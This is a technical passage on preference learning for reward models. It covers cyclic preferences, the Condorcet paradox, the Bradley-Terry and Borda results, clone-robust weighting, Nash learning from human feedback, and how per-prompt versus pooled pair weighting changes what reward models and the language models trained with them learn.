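Repeated judgments help distinguish random error from a real cycle in preferences. If the same annotator judges the same pairs many times, independently, and consistently prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A more often than the reverse, no set of Bradley-Terry scores can explain the judgments, because any such scores make the two cycles equally likely.

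A group can also produce a circle when none of its members makes an error or changes criteria. Here three annotators each have an orderly ranking:

| Pair | Annotator 1: A over B over C | Annotator 2: B over C over A | Annotator 3: C over A over B | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | A, two to one |
| B or C | B | B | C | B, two to one |
| C or A | A | C | C | C, two to one |

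This is the Condorcet paradox, named after the French mathematician who formalized it in 1785. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces the idea to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, when there are no tied votes, scores can agree with every majority only if the majorities contain no circle. It also proves that, for any panel of three or more annotators, a circle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. When three annotators rank three answers at random, the chance of a circle is only 12 in 216, or 5.6%. But nine answers contain 84 groups of three, and a circle in any one of them prevents scores from agreeing with every majority.

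The second theorem is weaker evidence against reward models than it sounds. It assumes that each annotator's ranking follows the Plackett-Luce formula, with the same scores for everyone. Under that assumption, Bradley-Terry describes the population exactly, and the circles appear because a small panel is an imperfect sample of it. If the answers' scores differ, a large enough panel would remove the circles. Permanent circles occur only in a population like the one in the table, where groups want different things.

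### What a forced ranking hides

A ranking cannot contain a cycle, so an annotator who follows the two-out-of-three rule has to break the cycle somewhere, perhaps by ranking A over B over C. Full rank breaking then produces the pairs A over B, B over C and A over C. The last pair reverses the choice the annotator would have made between A and C alone, and the training data doesn't show this conflict.

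Ranking also hides random error, because a person who orders the answers by rolling dice still produces a consistent list. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to show that consistency within one set of judgments does not indicate whether a second set would agree with it. Detecting this unreliability requires asking the same annotator to rank the same answers again.

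Researchers also use this conversion to measure how much judges agree. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) had experts rank three reports at a time and derived three pairwise verdicts from each ranking by assuming transitivity. This is a reasonable way to compare experts with models, but the resulting data can't be used to test whether the experts' preferences were transitive.

Circles between annotators can remain even after each annotator ranks the answers. If the three annotators in the table above rank the same answers, rank breaking produces nine pairs, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. But preference datasets usually have only one ranking for each set of answers, so even these circles are hard to see. A developer would see one annotator's order on one prompt and another's on the next, and would have to fit a single reward model to both.

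### How often judgments are circular

The standard measurement needs a verdict on every pair. In a consistent group of three answers, exactly one answer beats both of the others. If answer i has s_i wins, it beats both others in s_i(s_i − 1)/2 groups of three, so

number of circles = number of groups of three − sum over answers of s_i(s_i − 1)/2

Pokharel and colleagues describe how Kendall and Smith turned this count into a *coefficient of consistency*. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the number of circles to the largest number possible, so a judge with no circles scores 1.

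*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) counts every circular preference for JEV, an automated judge that compared all pairs of 80 written responses. Of the 82,160 groups of three, 639 (0.8%) were circular, and the coefficient was 0.97. Coin tosses would have produced about 20,500 circular groups. JEV was less consistent about the size of preferences. If one answer beats a second 70% of the time and the second beats a third 80% of the time, scores imply that the first should beat the third at least 80% of the time. This stronger condition held in only 80% of the ordered groups that the researchers tested, although the direction was right in 98%.

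Language models used as judges have had higher rates. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two older OpenAI models compare the answers of three other models to the same instructions. The judges read each pair in both orders, twice, and the researchers averaged the results. The table gives the share of instructions on which the judge's preferences were intransitive:

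| Quality of the three models | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Large gap, then large gap | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Large gap, then small gap | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Small gap, then large gap | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| Two small gaps | 8.5% | 20.9% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate is close to the 25% expected from coin tosses, and it hardly changes with the quality of the models being compared. Xu and colleagues suggest that this judge could not tell the answers apart and that its choices mostly reflected biases, such as a preference for one position on the page. GPT-4-Turbo's rate was highest when the three models were similar, as expected if the cause were random error.

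A judge whose preferences rarely form circles isn't necessarily reliable. Pokharel and colleagues found this when they had three language models decide who should receive housing help or emergency care first. The Llama model's preferences formed the fewest circles, but the Qwen model's rankings changed least when the researchers repeated the procedure.

Chawla and colleagues tested whether random error could explain the inconsistency. They gave seven open models every pair from sets of 50 items. The models compared jokes, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, and in dilemmas from the *Moral Machine* experiment they chose which of two people a runaway car should hit. Each model judged each pair repeatedly, with four wordings and with the items in both orders. The researchers then compared the violations of the stronger condition on preference sizes with those that a single ranking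 with random error would produce. In nearly every case the violations were too large for random error to explain, and they remained when the wording and the order of the items were fixed.

The researchers propose that a model switches between several orders, each consistent in itself, much as a group of voters would. A mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models predicted held-out pairs as well as or better than a single one in most cases. Some of the extra orders contained mistakes about particular items. One model usually placed Denver far down the list of cities by population, but ranked it third in two of its orders. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture contained only one order, even though the test had found more inconsistency than one order could explain. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a mixture of orders from errors that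 are correlated across pairs.

The evidence on circular preferences in people is more indirect, but repeated judgments show how much random error to expect. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. This rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

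If a person gives their usual verdict with probability q each time, two verdicts on the same pair agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 68% when q is 80%. Someone with a consistent usual order who judged three pairs with this reliability would produce a circle 16% of the time. This estimate comes from a very small sample and assumes that all pairs are equally hard and errors are independent, but it suggests that people could produce many circles without having any circular preferences.

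### What a Bradley-Terry fit returns

A reward model trained on circular preferences still returns scores. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the pairwise loss can be written as

loss = constant + average over comparisons of D(true win rate, predicted win rate)

Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero when the two rates are equal. Training therefore finds the scores whose predicted win rates are closest to the true ones, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. If some set of scores fits every pair exactly, the mismatch is zero whatever the frequencies are, but otherwise the frequencies affect which scores training finds.

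The three annotators above make a simple test case. Each majority is 67%, and the best scores depend on how often the dataset contains each pair:

| Pair | True win rate | Predicted, pairs equally common | Predicted, A–B four times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 67% | 50% | 61% |
| B over C | 67% | 50% | 44% |
| C over A | 67% | 50% | 44% |

When all pairs are equally common, the reward model gives A, B and C the same score. If A–B becomes four times as common as the other pairs and annotators' preferences stay the same, the model ranks A over C over B. This ranking matches the majority preference between A and B but reverses it for the other two pairs.

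Full rank breaking includes every pair from a ranking once, so all pairs appear equally often. For this case, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the scores rank the answers by their *Borda score*, the average rate at which an answer wins against the others. The term comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for their places on each ballot.

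The proof takes two steps:

1. At the best fit, the slope of the loss with respect to each score is zero. This happens when an answer's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate, which is its Borda score.
2. If A has a higher score than B, the model predicts a higher win rate for A against every other answer, and it predicts that A beats B. A's average predicted win rate is therefore higher, and by the first step so is its Borda score.

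The theorem assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each answer any score. A real reward model must also use what it learned from other prompts, so it will follow the Borda order only approximately.

### When the Borda winner loses a majority vote

The Borda order can differ from the majority's even when there is no circle. Suppose three annotators rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. A beats each of the other answers by three votes to two, but the Borda scores are:

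| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these rates scores B 0.31 points higher than A, so it predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, but the true rate is 40%. Further training of the language model would then favour B even though B loses the vote.

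B may be the better compromise, since two of the five annotators put A last and nobody puts B last. But a developer would be wrong to say that the reward model learns what most annotators prefer in this case.

The Borda rule also rewards dishonesty, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the three annotators who favour A still rank it first but falsely place C above B, B's Borda score falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with its unchanged 60%.

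Neither rule accounts for how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants, mostly from high-income families. Most users prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose leaving it out is worth one point to 80% of users, and including it is worth ten points to the other 20%. Including it has the higher average benefit, 2 points against 0.8, but loses 80% of the comparisons. The researchers prove that in general no algorithm can recover the order of average benefits from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because comparisons don't record the size of the benefits.

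### How the sampled answers change the result

A Borda score is an average over the other answers in the set, so it depends on which answers the language model happened to write. In the next table the five annotators keep the same opinions throughout, and only the set of answers changes:

| Answers in the set | Borda score of A | Borda score of B | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 60% | 40% | A |
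| A, B, C | 60% | 70% | B |
| A, B, C and a near-copy of C | 60% | 80% | B |
| A, B, C and three near-copies of B | 60% | 58% | A |

Adding C puts B ahead of A, although everyone agrees that C is worse than B. Adding near-copies of C increases B's lead, because B beats all of them. Adding near-copies of B reduces it, because B wins only half of its comparisons with them. None of this would happen if the annotators' preferences fitted the Bradley-Terry model, since the same scores would then fit any set of answers.

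Language models often write several similar answers to one prompt, so near-copies matter in practice. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) call a training method robust to approximate clones if adding an answer very similar to an existing one barely changes the scores. They prove that the standard Bradley-Terry fit, with a small penalty on large scores, lacks this property.

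Their remedy weights each answer by the share of all possible answers that lie closer to it than to any other answer in the set, and weights each pair by the product of its two answers' weights. In their example, three answers sit at corners of a square, and a fourth is then added close to one of them. The nearby original answer's weight falls from 0.375 to 0.025, and the new answer gets 0.395. Together the two have about as much weight as the original had alone, and the other weights change only slightly. The researchers prove that the weighted fit is robust if similar answers have similar value to every annotator.

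In the five-annotator example, splitting B's weight among its copies would restore B's lead over A, but that result applies only to the set A, B, C. If C were missing, removing copies would not add it, so the developer still has to decide which answers belong in the comparison. Per-prompt averaging doesn't help either, because it changes the weight of the whole prompt but not the relative weights of its answers.

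Procaccia and colleagues tried their method on one prompt, "Describe Paris". The language model GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, descriptions about romance had the highest average score, but after near-copies were added to the data, descriptions about art scored highest. Adding the near-copies hardly changed the averages from the weighted fit.

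The researchers built this example to show the problem, and they say it doesn't indicate how common harmful near-copies are. Their proof assumes many comparisons of every pair, while an answer in a real dataset may appear in only one comparison or ranking. The weights also depend on a numerical measure of text similarity, so two answers that differ by the word "not" could look like near-copies and still deserve very different scores.

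### Models without a single score

A *general preference model* avoids the problem by reading two answers together and estimating the probability that the first beats the second. It doesn't score answers individually, so it can represent circular preferences, but it has more to learn. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, note that n answers have n(n − 1)/2 separate win probabilities, while Bradley-Terry describes them with n − 1 numbers. For nine answers, that is 36 probabilities compared with 8 numbers. Comparing nine answers also takes at least 36 runs of the model, while a model that scores each answer separately needs nine.

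Without scores, a language model has no reward to maximize. Google DeepMind's *Nash learning from human feedback* instead sets up a game in which two language models answer the same prompt, and the one whose answer the preference model favours wins. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, at which neither model can raise its chance of winning by changing how it answers. Without the penalty for moving away from the starting model, a language model at this equilibrium wins at least half the time, on average, against any other.

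For the circle of A, B and C, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time. Against this mix, any single answer wins 67% of the time against one of the three, 33% against another and 50% against itself, which averages to 50%. Training with a reward model that scores all three equally would instead leave the language model's starting probabilities unchanged.

The method does not protect minorities in general. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that if one answer beats every other by a majority, the solution is to give that answer every time. In one of their examples, three answers beat one another in a circle and a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote, so the model gives only the fourth. In the five-annotator example, the model would always answer A, whichever row of the table above describes the sampled answers. Adding near-copies therefore would not change the result,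 but the two annotators who put A last would never get any other answer.

In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) study models that offer each user several answers to choose from. They prove that extra samples need not raise Nash learning's guaranteed win rate meaningfully above 50%, because it may produce the same majority answer every time. They propose a game with more players, whose solution keeps the answers varied. With k answers, this solution guarantees a win rate of k/(k + 1) against any model that gives one answer, which is 75% when k is three. The guarantee is mathematical, and users have to read more answers to benefit from it.

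According to Colaço Carr and colleagues, earlier experiments consistently found that methods based on pairwise preferences outperformed reward maximization in tasks with few steps. This is not direct evidence that circular preferences were the problem, because the methods also train the language model differently. The researchers describe existing methods as inefficient in tasks with many steps. They propose a new formulation that, under certain conditions, can be solved exactly in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, and they tested an approximate version in 13 simulated tasks.

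A less drastic option is to keep the scores but estimate how much they vary. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of possible scores for each answer. They used a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer:

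| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, judged by its low end | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging answers by the low end of the range penalizes those on which the two criteria conflict. This nearly halved the rate of harmful choices but lowered accuracy by two points. The method still puts all answers in one order, so it can't represent circular preferences, but a developer can use it to see when a score combines conflicting judgments.

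### The case for a single score

A single score can be a sensible summary even when the judgments contain cycles. If the cycles come from random error, a model that reproduces them has learned the errors. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their average value when the variation in value is independent and follows the same distribution for every answer. That distribution must meet mild conditions, but it doesn't have to be the one Bradley-Terry assumes.

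Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo's judgments were intransitive on 4% to 8.5% of instructions, but when they averaged over all the instructions, they found no cycles among the 20 models they compared. They then ranked the models by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to comparisons of every pair. This ranking had a 96.4% rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on human votes, compared with 95.0% for the usual method of testing each model against one fixed opponent. Chatbot Arena also uses Bradley-Terry scores, which may account for part of the agreement.

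JEV's results suggest a limit to this defence. A single order could reproduce almost all of JEV's verdicts, but the sizes of its preferences were much less consistent. This matters because reinforcement learning uses the sizes of the gaps between scores as well as their order.

The defence is weakest when the disagreement is between groups of people. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture to human choices from the Moral Machine experiment and found three orders. The largest, with 59% of the weight, favoured sparing children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, ranked doctors and executives above them, and the third had the remaining 15%. Collecting more votes would make the estimates of these shares more precise but would not reduce the disagreement. A single score has to combine the groups' preferences, and the weight each group gets depends on how many comparisons it supplies.

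## When a prompt's weight changes what the model learns

Preferences can conflict across topics, just as they can across groups of people. Annotators may prefer cautious answers to medical questions and direct answers to programming questions, and a reward model has to learn both preferences with one set of parameters. The number of pairs on each topic matters more when the model is less able to treat the topics separately.

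Suppose the training prompts cover topics A and B, which have total weights w_A and w_B. Training settles where the two topics' pulls on the parameters cancel:

w_A × (slope of topic A's loss) + w_B × (slope of topic B's loss) = 0

If one setting of the shared parameters minimizes both topics' losses, both slopes are zero there, so the weights make no difference. Otherwise, the two losses are lowest at different settings, and the ratio of the weights determines which setting minimizes their weighted sum.

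The weights affect the precision of the result even when the topics agree. That effect shrinks as the dataset grows, but the effect of a real conflict between topics does not.

### An example with cautious and direct answers

Suppose every answer is either cautious or direct. A very simple reward model gives direct answers a score of zero and cautious answers a score of c, the only number it can learn. There are equally many prompts on each topic:

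| | Topic A | Topic B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers ranked (K) | 9 | 4 |
| Cautious and direct answers | 4 and 5 | 2 and 2 |
| All pairs | 36 | 6 |
| Mixed pairs (one cautious, one direct) | 20 | 4 |
| Mixed pairs that the cautious answer wins | 70% | 30% |

Only the mixed pairs affect c, because two answers of the same kind always have the same score. The best fit predicts the weighted average of the two win rates, and c is the logarithm of the corresponding odds. With pooled pairs, the average is

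(20 × 0.7 + 4 × 0.3) / 24 = 63%

and c is log(0.633/0.367), or about +0.55. Per-prompt averaging divides each topic A pair by 36 and each topic B pair by 6, which gives

(20/36 × 0.7 + 4/6 × 0.3) / (20/36 + 4/6) = 48%

and c is about −0.07. The change of weights has reversed the model's preference. The first model favours the cautious answer on every prompt, so it picks the winner in 70% of the mixed pairs on topic A and 30% on topic B. The second favours the direct answer everywhere, and its accuracies are the other way round.

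The two topics are mirror images with equally many prompts, so one might expect per-prompt averaging to give exactly zero. It doesn't because it equalizes the total weight of all pairs, including those that have no effect on c. Mixed pairs are 67% of the pairs on topic B but only 56% on topic A. When a list is split as evenly as possible, this share falls towards 50% as the list gets longer, so averaging slightly favours the shorter rankings. Dividing by the number of mixed pairs would give zero:

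| Rule | Topic A's share of the weight on mixed pairs | Predicted win rate of cautious answers | Coefficient c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled pairs | 83% | 63% | +0.55 |
| Summed pair losses divided by K | 69% | 58% | +0.31 |
| Summed losses divided by the number of mixed pairs | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Per-prompt averaging | 45% | 48% | −0.07 |

If the model has a separate coefficient for each topic, pooling and per-prompt averaging both produce +0.85 on topic A and −0.85 on topic B, because multiplying a topic's loss by a positive constant does not change where its minimum is.

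The weighting changes what the model learns only if the conflicting topics also differ in K. If half the prompts on each topic had nine answers and half had four, with the same win rates, each topic would supply the same number of mixed pairs. A model with one coefficient would learn c = 0 under either weighting. A developer who assigns list lengths at random therefore avoids this problem, even with pooled pairs and a very simple model.

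### Averages over observations and averages over clusters

Statisticians have faced the same problem with medical data that comes in clusters, such as the teeth of one patient. Suppose one patient has 25 teeth, two of them decayed, and another has five, three of them decayed. Averaged over teeth, the rate of decay is 5/30, or 17%. Averaged over patients, whose rates are 8% and 60%, it is 34%. Both figures are correct, but the first describes the average tooth and the second describes the average patient.

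The averages differ because patients with fewer teeth tend to have worse ones. *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative* (Seaman, Pavlou and Copas, 2014) uses this example. This is called *informative cluster size*, meaning that a cluster's size is related to the outcome. In the example above, K is informative because the topic with longer rankings is also the one on which annotators prefer caution.

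Williamson, Datta and Satten (2003), in *Marginal Analyses of Clustered Data When Cluster Size Is Informative*, proposed weighting each observation by the inverse of its cluster's size. They showed that in large samples this is equivalent to drawing one observation at random from every cluster, analysing those, and averaging the results over many draws. If the clusters are prompts and the observations are pairs, the weighting is per-prompt averaging, and the sampling draws one random pair per prompt.

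Statisticians have also studied why averaging misses zero in the example. Seaman and colleagues describe a method by Huang and Leroux for cases where the mix of observations within a cluster depends on the cluster's size. The method divides each observation's weight by the number of observations of the same kind in the cluster. For the cautious and direct answers, this means dividing by the number of mixed pairs. The method works only if every cluster contains every kind of observation, and a prompt whose answers were all cautious would have no mixed pairs.

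The choice of average can noticeably change the estimated effect. Kahan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials*, reanalysed a trial of blood transfusion policies at six hospitals, which had between 91 and 201 patients each. Estimates of the average effect per patient and per hospital differed by more than 10% on five of 17 outcomes. On one measure of patients' health, the difference between the two policies was 4.15 points when every patient counted equally and 2.84 when every hospital did. The researchers say informative cluster size may be the reason.

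They also warn that common methods that choose weights for precision can estimate neither the average per patient nor the average per hospital when cluster size is informative. In a simulation in *Estimating Marginal Odds Ratios for Cluster Randomized Trials*, the true odds ratio was 0.84 to 0.85 for individuals and 0.89 to 0.90 for clusters, but one standard method gave 0.92 to 0.93. The same caution applies to dividing a prompt's summed losses by K. That rule came close to the best possible precision when one scoring function suited every prompt, but when topics conflict, it gives a coefficient of +0.31, which describes neither the average mixed pair nor the average prompt.

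### Choosing which prompts the result should describe

In *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026) weight prompts explicitly with a *target distribution*, which gives each test prompt a share of the total. One model's win rate against another is its average win rate across prompts, weighted by those shares. If a model wins 90% of the time on one prompt and 60% on another, and both count equally, its win rate is 75%.

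Without the shares, it may be impossible to say which model is better. Suppose the second figure were 30% instead of 60%. With equal shares, the model wins 60% of the time and is better than the other model. If the second prompt had six times the weight of the first, as a nine-answer prompt does relative to a four-answer prompt when pairs are pooled, the win rate would be 39% and the other model would be better.

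Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues then choose which prompts to show to human judges, favouring those likely to reveal a difference quickly. This changes how often each prompt comes up but not the target, because each judgment is weighted by the prompt's target share divided by the probability of choosing it. A prompt chosen at six times its target share therefore counts one sixth as much each time. The chance of declaring the worse model the winner stays below a preset limit, even if the method is poor at predicting which prompts will reveal a difference.

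Collecting nine answers to a prompt instead of four provides more evidence about that prompt. If the comparisons are pooled, it also gives the prompt more weight in training. Per-prompt averaging removes this effect, but it optimizes for the average prompt in the training set, which may differ from the average request users send. To reflect users' requests, a developer would also need to weight each topic by its share of real use divided by its share of the training prompts.

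### What example weights do in neural networks

A large network can fit far more complicated patterns than a model with one or two coefficients, so it is not obvious that weights affect it. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in 10,000 small images, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how often the networks answered "dog", but this effect had mostly gone after 1,000 passes through the data. Networks trained with different class weights agreed on 82% of test images, about as much as networks with identical class weights and different random starting points (78%).

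The reason lies in the shape of the loss. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by making its scores larger. For a pair in which the preferred answer leads by m points, the loss is close to e^−m when m is large. Multiplying this by six gives

6 × e^−m = e^−(m − 1.8)

so a weight of six has the same effect as shortening the lead by 1.8 points. That is a big change if leads are around one point, but hardly any change if they have grown to 50. For linear models, earlier theory had already shown that training on perfectly separable data converges to a boundary that depends only on where the examples lie. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later developed a formal explanation of the results for deep networks.

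Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on large parameters, which stops the scores from growing without limit, restored some of the effect of the weights, but dropout, another common way to prevent overfitting, did not. Removing examples from one class also had a lasting effect, and giving the remaining ones more weight did not undo it. For rankings, this suggests that discarding pairs and reducing their weight may produce different results in a network trained for a long time, even if the expected loss is the same.

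The size of the network relative to the dataset also matters. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied the intermediate case where a developer retrains only the last layer of a network and has more examples than parameters, but not vastly more. Weighting still works in this case, but the usual weights are too small. If a rare class makes up 20% of the examples, the common class is four times as large, so the usual weight is four. With one parameter for every five examples, their formula gives seven. With more than two parameters for every five examples, no weight can make the error rates of the two classes equal. Giving two groups the same total weight therefore doesn't guarantee that a model serves them equally well.

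Weights also affect the order in which a network learns. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with ten. Without weights, it could distinguish the common digits by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights that offset the imbalance, it had progressed evenly on all four by step 70. In a simplified mathematical model of the network, both versions end at the same solution. The time needed to distinguish two classes is inversely proportional to the square root of their number of examples, so a sixfold imbalance would make the rarer distinction take about 2.4 times as long to learn.

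### Reward models trained for a single pass

Training of reward models usually stops while weights still matter. InstructGPT's reward model was trained for only one pass through its data. Byrd and Lipton's closest experiment used BERT, a language model that developers usually fine-tune for three or four passes. With the most extreme weights, BERT's behaviour on test examples took more than 100 passes to stabilize. Preference data also contain many close calls and contradictory judgments, which a network can fit only by memorizing them, and one pass gives it little chance to do so.

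Direct evidence comes from *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained reward models with the usual Bradley-Terry loss on about 155,000 human preferences from Chatbot Arena, aiming to predict preferences about science, mathematics and programming. With equal weights, the loss on test pairs was 0.663, barely better than the 0.693 of a model that gives all answers the same score. The researchers then used a separate set of 6,796 pairs on these subjects to work out how a small change in each training example's weight would affect the result, and adjusted the weights step by step. Changing only the weights reduced the test loss to 0.557.

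The weights also helped larger models trained for a single pass. Driss and colleagues learned the weights with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, then kept them fixed while training models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 50,000 pairs. All three did better than they did with equal weights.

This shows that weights can change what a reward model learns under ordinary conditions, but it is weaker evidence about the sixfold imbalance from pooling. An algorithm chose these weights to produce the largest improvement it could find, and it could reduce the weight of individual bad labels as well as whole topics. The number of pairs in a ranking is a much cruder weight and may have little to do with anything that affects the result.

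An older experiment is closer to the example with topics A and B. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes reward models trained on two kinds of comparison, helpfulness and harmlessness. The two conflict because refusing is often right for a harmful request but wrong for an ordinary one. Models trained on only one kind did worse than chance on the other. When the researchers raised the weight of the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

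The researchers suggest that larger models are better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones, and so can apply a different standard to each. In the example's terms, the small model is closer to having one coefficient and the large model to having two. When they added comparisons of text summaries, which don't conflict with either goal, large models did as well on the mixture as on each kind of data separately.

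A tenfold change in weight is larger than the sixfold difference from pooling, so the small loss in the largest model is reassuring. But that result concerns a conflict that is usually easy to recognize from the prompt. Topics whose prompts look alike may be harder for a model to separate, as may annotators, whom the prompt doesn't identify. Accuracy also measures only which answer has the higher score, so weights could change the gaps between scores without changing accuracy.

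### From the weights to the language model's behaviour

In DPO, each pair's weight directly affects the language model. If two topics conflict and share parameters, the one with more weight can change the model's answers on the other. With a separate reward model, the pair weights affect the language model only through the scores its answers receive on a new set of prompts.

If the language model could fit every prompt perfectly, reinforcement learning with a penalty would lead to

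probability of an answer = constant × starting probability × e^(score/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the constant makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. The weights of the training pairs appear nowhere in this formula. They affect behaviour only by changing the scores, so they do no harm if the scores are right under any weighting.

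The example shows what happens when they aren't. Suppose the starting model gives a cautious answer half the time on both topics, and β is 0.5:

| Reward model | Cautious answers on topic A | Cautious answers on topic B |
|---|---|---|
| One coefficient, pooled pairs | 75% | 75% |
| One coefficient, per-prompt averaging | 46% | 46% |
| One coefficient per topic, either weighting | 84% | 16% |

With pooled pairs, the model becomes more cautious on topic B, where annotators prefer direct answers.

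A real language model also shares parameters between prompts and trains for a limited time, so the mix of prompts in this last stage gives the topics a second set of weights. InstructGPT's prompts for this stage had no rankings, so K could not affect their weight directly. A developer can choose this mix freely, but changing it can't correct a mistake in the reward model. Adding more prompts on topic B would only train the language model harder towards cautious answers, because the reward model scores those higher.

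A prompt's extra weight in reward model training can also carry over to reinforcement learning. In the experiments on helpfulness and harm, the reinforcement learning prompts came from the reward model's comparisons, along with others that a model wrote. If a developer took prompts from a file of pooled pairs without removing duplicates, a prompt with nine answers would appear 36 times, once for each pair, and would keep its extra weight during reinforcement learning.

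Experiments with prompt mixes show that giving a topic more weight doesn't reliably improve a model's performance on it. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, describes how the developers tuned the prompt mix for DPO within a fixed amount of data. Adding more programming prompts lowered the scores on programming tests. The developers explain that a topic's share of the prompts doesn't always match how strongly the preferred and rejected answers differ. The proportions still mattered, since mixes the developers designed by hand did better than random sampling.

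*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports a similar surprise in the reinforcement learning stage. The researchers added mathematics and programming prompts to a general collection and reduced the total to about 61,000, and overall performance tended to fall. Neither experiment isolates the effect of weight, because changing the mix also changed which prompts the model was trained on.

### Scores for answers to different prompts

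The pairwise loss compares only answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't determine the overall level of each prompt's scores. This level doesn't affect the formula for the language model's behaviour, because the normalizing constant cancels it. But it matters when developers compare scores across prompts, for instance to keep the best 30% of a large collection of answers as training data.

For example, the model with one coefficient per topic gives direct answers a score of zero, cautious answers on topic A +0.85 and cautious answers on topic B −0.85. A second version has the same pairwise loss but gives cautious answers on topic B zero and direct answers on that topic +0.85. If we pool the 13 answers to two prompts, one from each topic, and keep the six with the highest scores, both versions keep the four cautious answers on topic A. The second version also keeps the two direct answers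 on topic B, but in the first they are tied with the five direct answers on topic A, which annotators usually ranked lower than the cautious ones.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how much this matters. They had reward models score answers to many prompts, kept the top 30%, and checked how helpful human raters had found them on a scale from 0 to 4. In one experiment they trained small reward models on groups of four rated answers. One version learned both the differences within each group and the group's average rating, while another learned only the differences. The results for the larger of two model sizes, averaged over five runs, were:

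| Training target | Correct order within a prompt | Rating of the selected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Differences and correct averages | 75.3% | 0.118 points higher |
| Differences only | 76.1% | Baseline |

The model that was better at ordering answers to the same prompt was worse at choosing answers across prompts. A developer who compared the two on pair accuracy, the usual test, would therefore pick the wrong one for choosing across prompts. A third version, trained with the averages shuffled between prompts, also selected lower-rated answers than the version trained with the correct averages.

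In another experiment, the researchers took six existing reward models and subtracted the average score of the other answers to the same prompt from each answer's score. This kept the order within every prompt, but the selected answers' average rating fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Three of the models had learned from pairwise preferences, including the one with the largest drop. The scores from these three therefore contained useful information about differences between prompts, although the pairwise loss doesn't require any. This information may come from features that the network uses for all prompts. For example, if clear explanations win within each prompt, a prompt whose answers are all clear will tend to have high scores.

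Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did not vary the weights of pairs, so their results don't show whether pooling affects these differences. Driss and colleagues' results suggest that weights can affect them. They ranked chatbots by the average score of their answers, which compares scores across prompts because each chatbot in the Arena data had answered different prompts. The rank correlation with the ranking from human votes was 0.65 with equal weights and 0.92 with weights chosen to improve their ranking, although the reward model still trained on ordinary pairs. Better scores within prompts could account for part of the gain.

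It is also unclear how much such differences affect a finished language model. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fine-tuned models on preference data selected with either the original or the adjusted scores and detected no difference in the results.

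## Which topics and annotators gain weight in real datasets

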